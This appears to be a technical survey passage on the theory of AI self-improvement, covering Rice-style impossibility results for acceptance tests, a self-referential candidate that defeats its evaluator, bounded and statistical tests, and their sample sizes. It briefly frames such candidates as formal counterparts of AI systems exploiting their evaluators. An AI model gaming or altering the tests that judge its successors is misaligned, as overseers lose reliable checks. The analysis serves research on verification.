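These results show that a program cannot design a more capable one only if greater capability requires greater complexity, and chess is a counterexample. Given enough time and memory, a short program can play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game before each move. This search always finishes because the rules force every game to end. A table that gives a randomly chosen legal move for each of a billion positions is far more complex than this program, but it plays no better than somebody who moves at random. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each entry takes about five bits and the table has a complexity of roughly five billion bits.

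A chess program that searches every possible continuation is useless in a real game, because chess has more than $10^{40}$ possible positions. Given enough time, though, it could print a table of the best move in every position. A successor that looked up its moves in this table could play perfect chess at one second per move, while the original could not finish choosing its first move. The table is hardly more complex than the program that printed it, because the improvement is entirely in speed, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure.

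No computer could store that table, but AlphaZero is a practical example. It learned chess and other games by playing against itself, with no data from human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, while the trained networks are large and play better than people. By the standard measures, training added almost no information. Finzi and colleagues therefore use a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information. They add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, so it isn't a measure of capability either.

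Time limits also explain the flaw in a short impossibility proof by Yampolskiy. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if "can solve" means "can solve eventually, by any route". If it means "can solve within an hour", there is no contradiction, because a program that fails within the hour may spend a year writing a successor that succeeds within the hour.

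Complexity matters more for facts that nobody can calculate. A directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers contains about 33 million bits. A closed program of one million bits could not produce that directory in any feasible number of generations, however well it reasoned. The same applies to much of what people know about the world, such as the results of experiments.

But AI systems can take in outside information by reading documents, running experiments and learning from users. Mahoney estimates that the human brain can learn $10^9$ bits of knowledge, although the genetic information behind it is only $10^7$ bits. If these figures are roughly right, a person can learn a hundred times as much information as they inherit. McCabe considers the whole issue "moot" because the input to any real device is hugely complex.

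Random bits also remove the limit on complexity. A formula from Finzi and colleagues implies that a record of 1,000 coin flips has a more than 99.9% chance of having a complexity above 990 bits. A program that adds such a record to its successor will almost certainly make the successor more complex, but no more capable. Random changes can improve capability if some process keeps the useful ones, as in Chaitin's later model of evolving programs.

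### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose an AI version of von Neumann's threshold. Von Neumann's automaton needed a complete structural description, which listed its parts and how to assemble them. They argue that sustained self-improvement needs a complete functional description, which models how the system processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation, and conjecture that a system without it can't keep improving itself unaided.

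A program can, in a limited sense, produce something more complex than itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene allows a program to obtain its own text and work on it. Such a program can simulate itself for a fixed number of steps, evaluate the result, and print a modified version of its text. This construction shows that such programs exist, but not that their modifications are improvements.

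Zhang and colleagues argue that introspection is necessary by considering a finite system that can compute and make any prescribed edit to any part of its own text, without receiving that text from outside. One possible edit is to change nothing, so the system must be able to print its whole text. It cannot store a literal copy, because a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything else, so it must hold a description that it can expand, much like von Neumann's tape.

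This argument supports a narrower claim than the conjecture. A system can make a useful edit without being able to make every possible edit. For example, a program that doubles the time limit in a halting detector has to find only one number. The theorem also excludes systems that read their own code from a disk and systems that change at random, as in evolution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both exclusions and regard such systems as below the threshold, but that classification doesn't show that the systems can't improve. The theorem requires a description of the system's code, but a system may have its complete code without knowing which change would help.

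Their proof that an introspective program can rewrite itself into any source code shows that a suitable modification rule exists for every target, but not that a given program will reach that target. By their definitions, the rule stored in a program determines its next version, so a program whose rule is to leave the text unchanged will never become any other. The proof substitutes other rules, including one that simply outputs the desired text.

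Zhang and colleagues find only partial self-knowledge in current language models. In one experiment they review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage. These results bear on whether a model could edit itself with understanding, but Good's argument doesn't require a system to edit itself. It can write its successor as a separate program, which requires knowing how to build a good system, and that may be very different from knowing how it works itself.

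## Why no general test can recognise every better successor

A system that writes its own successors has to decide which of them to adopt. In many AI pipelines this decision is automatic. An agent proposes a change to its code, prompts or weights, and a set of tests or a second model accepts or rejects it. Such an acceptance test has to stop and give a verdict, however long the candidate might run. Moser and colleagues prove that if "better" depends on everything a program might eventually do, no acceptance test is right about every candidate.

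### The score and the two guarantees

The proof uses a very simple measure of capability. Every program $p$ has a score

$$J(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p \text{ halts on input 0 and outputs 1,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A candidate $q$ is a strict improvement on $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. With this score, that means $q$ outputs 1 on input 0 and $p$ does not. Every program has a definite score, but by Rice's theorem no procedure can compute it for every program.

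An acceptance test *V* takes the texts of $p$ and $q$, always stops, and either accepts or rejects $q$ as a replacement for $p$. It is sound if it accepts only strict improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. A system using a test with both properties would accept every better successor it tested and never replace itself with something no better. Theorem 1 of the paper states that no such test exists.

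### A candidate that runs its own test

Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, and let $q$ be a program that runs *V* on the pair ($p$, $q$) and then behaves so that *V*'s verdict is wrong. This resembles the program D that defeats a supposed halting decider, except that D received its own text as input, whereas $q$ has to produce its own text to pass it to *V*. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

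Let $f$ be any procedure that turns one program text into another and always stops. By the theorem, some program $e$ computes the same function as $f(e)$, though their texts may differ. For example, if $f$ adds a blank line to every program, it changes every text but no program's behaviour. A more surprising example is an $f$ that turns each program $p$ into a program that prints the text of $p$. By the theorem, some program $e$ behaves like $f(e)$, so $e$ prints its own text.

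The proof is short:

1. For any text $x$, let $d(x)$ be a program that runs program $x$ on the input $x$, treats the output as a new program, and runs that program on whatever input $d(x)$ received.
2. Let $v$ be a program that turns any text $x$ into $f(d(x))$.
3. Let $e$ be $d(v)$.

When $e$ runs, it first runs $v$ on $v$, which outputs $f(d(v)) = f(e)$. Then $e$ runs $f(e)$ on its own input, so it does whatever $f(e)$ does.

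For Theorem 1, let $f(e)$ be a program that runs *V* on the pair ($p$, $e$), outputs 0 if *V* accepts $e$, and outputs 1 if *V* rejects it. The recursion theorem supplies a program $q$ that behaves like $f(q)$. There are two possibilities:

- If *V* accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and scores no higher than $p$. *V* has accepted a candidate that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- If *V* rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and scores higher than $p$. *V* has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

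Suppose that *V* runs each candidate for 1,000 steps and accepts it if it outputs 1 in that time. $q$ starts by running *V* on $q$, which takes more than 1,000 steps. *V* therefore rejects $q$, and $q$ then outputs 1. A test with a limit of a million steps would accept this $q$, but the same construction would produce another program that the new test wrongly rejects.

The argument works only if *V* always stops. Otherwise, a procedure could run the candidate and accept it if it ever outputs 1. Since $p$ outputs 0, this procedure would accept every improvement on $p$ and nothing else, but it would run forever on any candidate that never stops.

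The choice of score matters much less. Moser and colleagues show that the construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided one achievable score is higher than another. The candidate $q$ imitates a low-scoring program if *V* accepts it and a high-scoring one if *V* rejects it. For example, if the score is strength at chess with unlimited thinking time, $q$ plays badly when accepted and well when rejected.

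### Searching for one improvement

A system might not need to judge every candidate correctly if it can find one that is an improvement. Theorem 2 deals with this weaker aim. A generator is a program that lists candidates to replace $p$. A searcher receives $p$ and the generator's full text, always stops, and either returns a candidate from the list or reports that it found none. A searcher is sound if every candidate it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it returns a candidate whenever the list contains an improvement, so it may pass over any number of good candidates.

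No searcher has both properties for every generator. Let $p$ output 0 again, and let the generator list a program $q$ followed by endless copies of $p$. When $q$ runs, it applies the searcher to $p$ and the generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns $q$ and 1 if it does not. The recursion theorem allows the generator and $q$ to refer to each other. If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement on $p$. If the searcher does not return $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, but the searcher has either reported finding none or returned $p$, which is not an improvement.

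Searching is as hard as judging here because the list contains only one candidate worth considering. If the generator also listed a program that clearly outputs 1, a searcher could return that program and ignore $q$. Even in the case where every searcher fails, writing a better successor is trivial, because a program that outputs 1 improves on one that outputs 0, but the theorem requires the searcher to choose from the list. In Good's argument, by contrast, the machine designs its own successor and may choose a design that it can evaluate.

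### Random, hidden and changing tests

Although $q$ works by predicting the test's verdict, using coin flips to make the verdict unpredictable does not solve the problem. Moser and colleagues prove that if *V* flips coins and stops whatever they show, it cannot both accept every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and accept anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. If the test never uses more than ten flips on some pair of programs, for example, there are only 1,024 sequences to try. If *V* could do both, accepting whenever this probability is at least 1/2 would give a sound and complete test without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

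Hiding the test's code makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists, so the test is still wrong about some candidate. A proposer may also learn to predict the test's verdicts by querying it or by seeing which earlier candidates passed. A test that changes with experience fails too, because in each possible state it is an ordinary test that is wrong about some candidate.

A system could also generate candidates with no information about the test. Moser and colleagues note that this blocks the self-referential construction. But this alone doesn't restore the guarantee, because a program that prints every possible string also uses no information about the test, and its list includes $q$. The guarantee becomes possible only if something keeps candidates like $q$ off the list.

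Moser and colleagues exempt tests that consult a person, arguing that these are not computable procedures that always stop. Whether the exemption holds in principle depends on whether a program could reproduce the person's judgement, which is disputed. If one could, and the person always reached a verdict, then the person and the test together would be another acceptance test that gives the wrong result for some candidate. A person can still add information that the automatic part lacks, which may make mistakes much rarer.

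### What the theorems add, and how far they reach

For a fixed $p$, improving on $p$ is a non-trivial property of what $q$ computes, so Theorem 1 nearly restates Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge.

Moser and colleagues claim to add three things. Their proof constructs a specific candidate that defeats the test, which they regard as a formal counterpart of AI systems that learn to exploit their evaluators. They extend the result from judging candidates to searching for them. They also prove, in Theorem 3, that both guarantees hold again when the score is bounded and the number of candidates is limited. The search result seems the most substantial addition to the impossibility results, because some textbook proofs of Rice's theorem already use the recursion theorem to build a program much like $q$. Moser and colleagues claim no new techniques in computability theory.

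The paper comes with a formalisation of Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. This is good evidence that the theorems follow from the definitions, but it is not evidence about whether the definitions fit real AI systems.

The theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a test that is right about every pair of programs. Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, by rejecting every candidate or accepting every candidate respectively. Every test makes infinitely many mistakes, for the same reason that every correct halting detector leaves infinitely many programs undecided. But a system might run for centuries without proposing a candidate that its test misjudges, and the theorems don't show how common such candidates are.

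As Moser and colleagues point out, the theorems do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur. It can even continue forever under a test that is sound but incomplete. Let a program's score be the whole number it prints on input 0, or 0 if it never prints one. This score depends only on what the program computes, so no test for it is both sound and complete. Now suppose a test accepts a candidate exactly when the current program is literally "print $m$", the candidate is literally "print $n$", and $n$ is greater than $m$. This test always stops and never accepts a program that is no better, but it rejects infinitely many better programs that have some other form. A system that starts with "print 1" can still pass it endlessly, though these improvements are trivial.

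### Whether intelligence is the right kind of property

Theorem 1 assumes that the score depends only on what a program computes, but a realistic measure of capability may also depend on how fast the program runs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) raises this objection to earlier work that used Rice's theorem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) had argued that no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, or whether it is safely contained.

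Fox defines a trait as any set of machines. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. All other traits are syntactic. "Sorts every list correctly" is semantic. "Sorts every list of a thousand items within a second" is syntactic, because adding a delay to a program can remove the trait without changing any answer. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits.

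Fox then conjectures that intelligence is a time-bounded trait, meaning that every intelligent machine answers within some computable time limit that depends on the length of the question. Fox's example is a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to reply to each message, which people would hardly call intelligent. Fox is more confident that superintelligence is time-bounded, because a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity must also outdo them at very fast chess. Any time-bounded trait that some machine has is syntactic, because one can always slow a machine down past the limit. If the conjecture is right, Rice's theorem does not settle whether intelligence is decidable.

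This means that Theorem 1 applies directly only to "better" in a sense that ignores running time. This limit does not contradict the theorem, whose assumption about the score is explicit.

Fox claims only that the question is open, and some syntactic traits are undecidable. Fox gives one way to prove that a trait is undecidable, which works if the trait includes every machine that computes some function, plus a finite number of other machines. A time-bounded trait never meets this condition, because it always excludes the slow machines that compute the same function.

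A different construction shows that limiting a program's running time does not always make questions about it decidable. For any program *M* that needs no input, one can build a program *N* that answers simple questions. Given a question *n* characters long, *N* runs *M* for *n* steps. If *M* has stopped by then, *N* gives a wrong answer, and otherwise it gives the right one. *N* is always fast because its work grows only modestly with the length of the question. It answers every question correctly if *M* never halts, but gets infinitely many wrong if *M* halts. A program that could decide which fast programs are always right could therefore solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes from having infinitely many questions. With a finite list, one could run *N* on each question and check the answers.

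### Whether an agent can certify its own generality

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, includes resource limits from the start and still reaches an impossibility result. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is here a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a budget. The budget covers computing, memory, time, training samples and the use of tools. An agent has to meet nine requirements, which include adapting to new tasks, coping with small changes to them, and judging its own chances of success accurately. The requirement of breadth is that

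$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\Pi(\tau,A;B)$ is the performance of agent *A* on task $\tau$ with budget *B*, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the tasks come. If $\delta$ is 0.05, for example, the agent must reach the pass mark $\theta$ on tasks that make up at least 95% of the probability.

Majumdar argues that this definition depends only on behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every agent whether that agent meets it. It follows that no agent can contain such a program. Majumdar concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying that it or its successor has general intelligence.

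This definition tests whether a single agent reaches a fixed standard, whereas Moser's compares a candidate with the current program. This definition also treats two agents as equivalent if they behave alike within the same budget, but Moser's score, like Rice's theorem, concerns what programs compute with unlimited time.

The second difference leaves a gap in the proof. Majumdar applies Rice's theorem by treating a run that exceeds its budget as a computation that never ends. But a computer can tell when a run has exceeded its budget, whereas it cannot always tell that a run will never end. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, each marked automatically and limited to a billion steps. Running a deterministic agent on all 100 would show whether it meets the requirement of breadth. The other requirements compare similar scores, so a finite number of runs can settle them too if they involve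 finitely many cases. The theorem as stated does not exclude such cases, so it is too broad.

With infinitely many tasks, a perfect certifier may be impossible, because an agent built like *N* could meet the breadth requirement if *M* never halts and fall just short if *M* halts. But if the probabilities and time limits are computable, one can run an agent on a finite set of tasks that accounts for 99.9% of the probability. This gives its success rate to within 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to judge any agent whose rate is not very close to the required one.

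The corollary about self-certification rules out only a procedure inside an agent that judges all agents correctly. An agent that always answers "yes" when asked about itself is still right if it qualifies, although its answer is no evidence that it does. A system that improves itself needs to compare itself only with the successors it proposes, and Majumdar accepts that an agent may improve its measured performance on the tasks it observes.

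## How restricting the problem makes the test possible

The theorems that rule out a perfect acceptance test assume that a candidate may be any program, and that its score may depend on everything it would ever do. In practice, computers have finite memory and evaluations end. If a developer restricts the candidates, the score or the degree of certainty required, a test can provide guarantees that are impossible in general. Such tests can take anywhere from seconds to longer than the age of the universe.

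### Finite memory

Suppose a program runs on a machine with *n* bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, and receives no input after it starts. The memory has at most $2^n$ possible states, and each state determines the next one. If the machine is still running after $2^n$ steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same loop forever. Running the program for $2^n$ steps therefore shows whether it ever halts.

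With 20 bits this takes about a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once. With 300 bits, enough to store 37 characters of text, it takes about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers, would need more than $10^{64}$ years. For a laptop with 16 billion bytes of memory, the number of steps has more than 38 billion digits.

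Many programs repeat a state much sooner, and a checker can detect this by running two copies, one at twice the speed of the other. If the program loops, both copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time. This method doesn't help with a program that counts through nearly all its states before it stops.

The two copies also need twice the memory of the original program. A cleverer checker might need less, but not much less than *n* bits. If a checker for all *n*-bit programs fitted into far fewer than *n* bits, an *n*-bit program could contain the checker, run it on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicted. On finite machines, the diagonal construction therefore proves only that a checker must be roughly as large as the programs it checks.

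### Languages in which every program halts

A programming language can guarantee halting by allowing a loop only if the number of passes is fixed when the loop begins. Every program in such a language stops, but it may take a very long time:

```
x = 1
repeat n times:
    y = 1
    repeat x times:
        y = y + y
    x = y
output x
```

For *n* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, this program outputs 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. For *n* = 5, the output is a number with 19,729 digits. For *n* = 6, the inner loop would have to run as many times as that number in its last round, so the program certainly halts, but nobody will ever see it halt.

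In such a language, one can decide whether a candidate outputs 1 on input 0 by running it. The candidate that defeats every general test by running the test on itself and doing the opposite can't be written in this language. It would have to include the test, and therefore a program *I* that can run any program in the language, so that *I*(*p*, *x*) is the output of program *p* on input *x*. If the language had such a program, it would also have a program *D* that outputs *I*(*p*, *p*) + 1 on input *p*. Let *d* be the text of *D*. Then *D*(*d*) = *I*(*d*, *d*) + 1 = *D*(*d*) + 1, which is impossible. So the test has to be written in a more powerful language than the candidates. A system confined to the weaker language can still try out successors, but it has to impose a time limit on them.

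Even in this language, no program can decide whether two programs agree on every input. The language allows the earlier example *N*, a fast program that starts giving wrong answers if another program *M* halts, because *N* needs only a loop with a fixed number of passes. *N* agrees with a program that is always right if and only if *M* never halts, so a program that could always detect agreement would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no general procedure can establish that a successor is at least as good as its predecessor on infinitely many questions.

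### Decidable logics

A developer can also settle questions about infinitely many inputs by restricting what the programs calculate. Presburger arithmetic is a language for statements about whole numbers that uses addition, equality, order, the usual logical connectives, and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". It can express that every number is even or odd, by saying that for every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* = *y* + *y* or *x* = *y* + *y* + 1. It can't multiply one variable by another, so it can't define prime numbers or state Goldbach's conjecture. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides whether any statement in this language is true. Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* describes the language as the first-choice logic for reasoning about systems with infinitely many states.

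Suppose two versions of a delivery scheduler use a fixed number of additions and comparisons, and the score is the total delay. A developer might call the new version better if it never causes a longer delay than the old one and sometimes causes a shorter one. Presburger arithmetic can express this condition, so an acceptance test for such schedulers can be sound and complete, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs.

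The worst-case cost is very high. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that any decision procedure takes at least

$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps on some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. If *c* were 0.1, for example, some statements of 100 symbols would take at least $2^{1024}$ steps, a number with 309 digits. Fischer and Rabin showed that the same bound applies to the length of proofs, so a lucky guess at the right proof wouldn't help, because writing the proof down would take too long. There is also an upper bound. *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* cites a result by Derek Oppen that one standard procedure needs at most triply exponential time, which adds one more level to the tower of exponents.

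Much of the running time comes from alternating "for every" and "there is". According to *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014), fixing the number of alternations removes roughly one exponent. But even one alternation can make a problem hard. *Presburger arithmetic, rational generating functions, and quasi-polynomials* (2012) gives the example of deciding whether there is an *a* such that some condition holds for every *b*. This is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Comparing schedulers avoids the worst of this difficulty because "never longer" and "sometimes shorter" are separate statements, so no alternation is needed.

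### Fixed neural networks

A neural network with fixed weights performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so a single run always halts. Proving something about all inputs is harder. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study whether a network has any input that satisfies one set of linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies another. A developer could use this to compare an old and a new network that each output a score, by joining them into one network that outputs the new score minus the old one. If no permitted input makes the difference negative, the new network never scores lower than the old one on those inputs.

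The networks in this study consist of piecewise linear nodes. The most common kind, a ReLU node, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so it is either on or off. Once we fix which nodes are on, the whole network is a linear function, and we can use standard methods to check quickly whether a suitable input exists. A network with *k* ReLU nodes has at most $2^k$ on/off patterns, so we can answer the question by checking every pattern. With 300 nodes, there are again up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

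Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. Here the solution to check is a pattern of nodes. An earlier proof, by Katz and colleagues, used the input itself as the solution but didn't show that a suitable input always has a short description. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, because the nodes can act as logic gates. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

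$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from such gates can encode a logic puzzle, and finding an input that produces the highest possible output then means solving the puzzle.

Most computer scientists expect that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved it, so NP-hardness is a weaker result than the Presburger bound. Sälzer and Lange note that no known algorithm for this problem scales to large networks. Language models also use operations that aren't piecewise linear, and an agent runs its model many times, with other code in between. If a model has limited numerical precision and a limited prompt length, one could in principle try every prompt, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 pieces.

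### Tests with a time limit

It is much cheaper to restrict the score. A bounded score measures performance on finitely many tasks under a fixed time limit, so one can always compute it by running the program. Moser and colleagues use this in their Theorem 3, which restores the guarantees that their first two theorems rule out. The bounded score of a program is 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. A generator proposes at most *B* candidates and has $T_E$ steps to produce each one. The searcher then works as follows:

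1. It runs the current program for up to *T* steps to find its score.
2. It runs the generator for up to $T_E$ steps to obtain the next candidate, and skips that candidate if the generator doesn't finish.
3. It runs the candidate for up to *T* steps and returns it if it scores higher than the current program.
4. Otherwise it goes back to step 2, and after *B* attempts it reports that it found no improvement.

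The searcher simulates at most $T + B(T_E + T)$ steps. If *T* is one million, $T_E$ is ten million and *B* is 100, this comes to about 1.1 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can run easily. Any candidate the searcher returns has a higher bounded score than the current program. If the generator produces all *B* candidates in time and at least one is an improvement, the searcher will return an improvement.

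The self-referential candidate *q* no longer causes a mistake. Suppose *q* runs the searcher and then acts contrary to the verdict. To reach a verdict on *q*, the searcher must simulate *q* step by step. If *q* stopped after *t* ≤ *T* steps, simulating it would take at least *t* steps. But *q* contains that simulation and does further work afterwards, so it would take more than *t* steps, which is a contradiction. Therefore *q* runs out of time and scores 0. If *q* outputs 1 later, the searcher has missed an improvement under the unlimited score, but it was still correct to pass over *q* under the bounded score.

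The limits can vary with the current program and the generator, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts searching. A developer can therefore give more capable systems longer tests without losing the guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the tasks and time limits in the test.

### When the test score rises and the true score falls

Moser and colleagues also show that a long series of correct decisions about a bounded score can make a system worse. For example, suppose there are six tasks, the true score is the number a program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within the time limit. The first program solves all six just after the limit. Each successor solves one more task immediately than the program before it, never solves one more, and is still late on the rest.

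| Program | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved late | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A test that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts every successor in this series. The score on the test rises from 0 to 3, while the number of tasks the system can solve falls from 6 to 3. This can happen without any candidate deceiving the test or having information about it.

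Whether this counts as a decline depends on how useful late answers are. For a program that steers a car, a late answer may be useless, in which case the fourth program is the best. But a late answer may be nearly as good as a fast one when the program looks for mathematical proofs, in which case the system has lost half its ability. The example doesn't show how often real systems drift this way, because Moser and colleagues constructed the programs to produce the effect.

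Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. In this example, even a slightly longer limit would reveal the loss, and the developer could then return to the first program if the old versions are still available. They leave open how fast the true score can fall when the system that proposes successors adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

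### Testing on a sample of tasks

Even with time limits, an exact test can take too much computation. Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to agents that act in an environment. The extension requires limits on the number of rounds, the possible actions and observations, and the computing time per action. The probabilities and rewards must also be fractions that a program can calculate. A program can then calculate the expected reward by going through every possible course of events. With ten possible observations in each of 20 rounds, there may be $10^{20}$ courses of events. The alternative is to test a sample and accept a small risk of error.

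Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose acceptance tests of this kind. The current program and the candidate attempt the same *n* tasks. Each task counts as +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the current program does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of these numbers is the difference between the two success rates on the sample. If the tasks are independent and the candidate is in fact no better, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it will appear better by *g* or more:

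$$\Pr(\text{observed difference} \ge g) \le e^{-ng^2/2}.$$

Using $n = 2\ln(1/\alpha)/g^2$ tasks is enough to keep this chance below $\alpha$. For an apparent advantage of 5 percentage points ($g = 0.05$) and an error rate of 1% ($\alpha = 0.01$), that is about 3,700 tasks.

If a developer tries 80 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, there are 80 chances for a useless candidate to score well by luck. Allowing each candidate an error rate of 0.01/80 keeps the total at no more than 1%. The required number of tasks then doubles to about 7,200. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even 8,000 candidates would need only about 10,900 tasks.

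These numbers protect against accepting a candidate that is no better. They don't ensure that the test accepts one that is. If a candidate is truly 5 points better, its advantage on the sample will be less than 5 points about half the time. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of tasks that is enough to accept a candidate with a true advantage of $\mu$ with a probability of at least $1-\beta$:

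$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

If the candidate's true advantage is 5 points, a test with a 1% error rate and a 90% chance of accepting it requires about 10,700 tasks. The candidate then passes if its measured advantage is at least about 2.9 points.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it doesn't account for how often the two programs differ. If they agree on most tasks, a smaller sample is enough. Suppose that in a sample of 400 tasks, only the candidate solves 40 and only the current program solves 20, which is again a difference of 5 points. If the candidate were no better, the current program would be at least as likely as the candidate to be the one that solved each of these 60 tasks, and the chance of the candidate solving 40 or more of them would be at most about 0.7%.

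Wu and colleagues used an exact test like this to judge two changes to an image classifier, each on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where the current model was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the current model was right, so the test accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher than the current model on the images used to choose it. On the new draws, it was right on 401 where the current model was wrong, and wrong on 405 where the current model was right, so the test rejected it. Each test took about half a minute, while training each round's candidates took more than an hour. Testing an agent is likely to take far longer, because the agent may need minutes or hours for a single task.

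In a simulation by the same team, such tests prevented mistakes in one setting but were unnecessary in another. A program repeatedly adjusted a numerical routine, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it adopted every change that did better on a sample of eight tasks, it adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of the runs. With a further statistical test, it never did so, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. When the routine had to meet a stricter standard of accuracy, the program made no such mistakes with the eight-task sample alone, so the further test only added evaluations.

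### A long series of successors

A system that keeps improving itself will face many such tests, and if each had a 1% error rate, a useless successor would eventually pass. The permitted error can instead shrink from one test to the next. If the *k*th test has an error rate of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, the rates add up to no more than $\delta$, however many tests there are. With $\delta$ = 0.01 and an apparent advantage of 5 points, the number of tasks needed grows slowly, from about 4,200 for the first test to about 25,800 for the millionth.

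But the tests do have to grow. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a test that uses some measured feature of a proposed change to classify it as safe or unsafe. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in this feature, a stricter test rejects more of both. Suppose the two groups differ by one standard deviation on average, and the developer will accept an average of one unsafe change per million unsafe proposals. The best possible test then accepts only about 87 in every million safe changes. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit on acceptances when the strength of the evidence in each test is bounded, and note that stronger evidence can avoid it.

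The developer also has to fix the number of tasks in advance. Adding tasks until a candidate happens to pass gives it extra chances, so a test that allows repeated checks needs a stricter formula. And the system must not be able to alter the test or its record of past errors.

### Whether the tasks represent the ones that matter

All these figures assume that the tasks are drawn independently from the population of tasks the developer cares about. 3,700 programming exercises built from ten templates carry much less information than 3,700 unrelated ones. If the system will mostly answer medical questions, even a large and perfectly drawn sample of programming exercises may be of little use.

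Chance results are a particular problem for self-improving agents, because they often base their changes on tasks they have failed. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks and fails about 500. An exact copy would solve about 250 of those at the next attempt, which would look like a great improvement, but it would also fail about half the tasks that the original solved.

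Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore count both kinds of change. They study agents that rewrite their own scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and other code around a fixed language model. Let *Z* be the current agent's failure rate, and let *L* be the contribution to the overall score from changes on failed tasks. If performance on the tasks that the agent already solves changes by at most $\delta$ on average, then

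$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)\delta.$$

For example, if the agent fails 40% of the time and $\delta$ is 5 points, a contribution of more than 3 points from failed tasks guarantees an overall improvement.

A test based on this inequality stops working as the agent approaches a perfect score. The test counts the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss, and eventually the agent has too few failures left for fixing them to outweigh that loss. If an agent fails 10% of the time, $\delta$ is 5 points and the combined measurement error is 2 points, no further improvement can pass the test once the agent's expected score reaches 93.5%. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses allows improvement beyond this limit, though confirming smaller gains can require more and more evaluation.

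Adopting a successor can also change the tasks. If a coding agent becomes better at small repairs, its users may give it larger projects, and the old sample of tasks no longer represents its work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines several established statistical methods to handle a series of self-proposed changes, including a correction for such shifts. Each method has its own guarantee, but Sengupta doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the agent being tested also chooses which changes to propose.

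## Successors accepted only with a proof

A statistical test always leaves some chance of adopting a useless successor, and it covers only the kinds of task in the sample. A mathematical proof would remove both problems if its axioms are true. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

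### The parts of the machine

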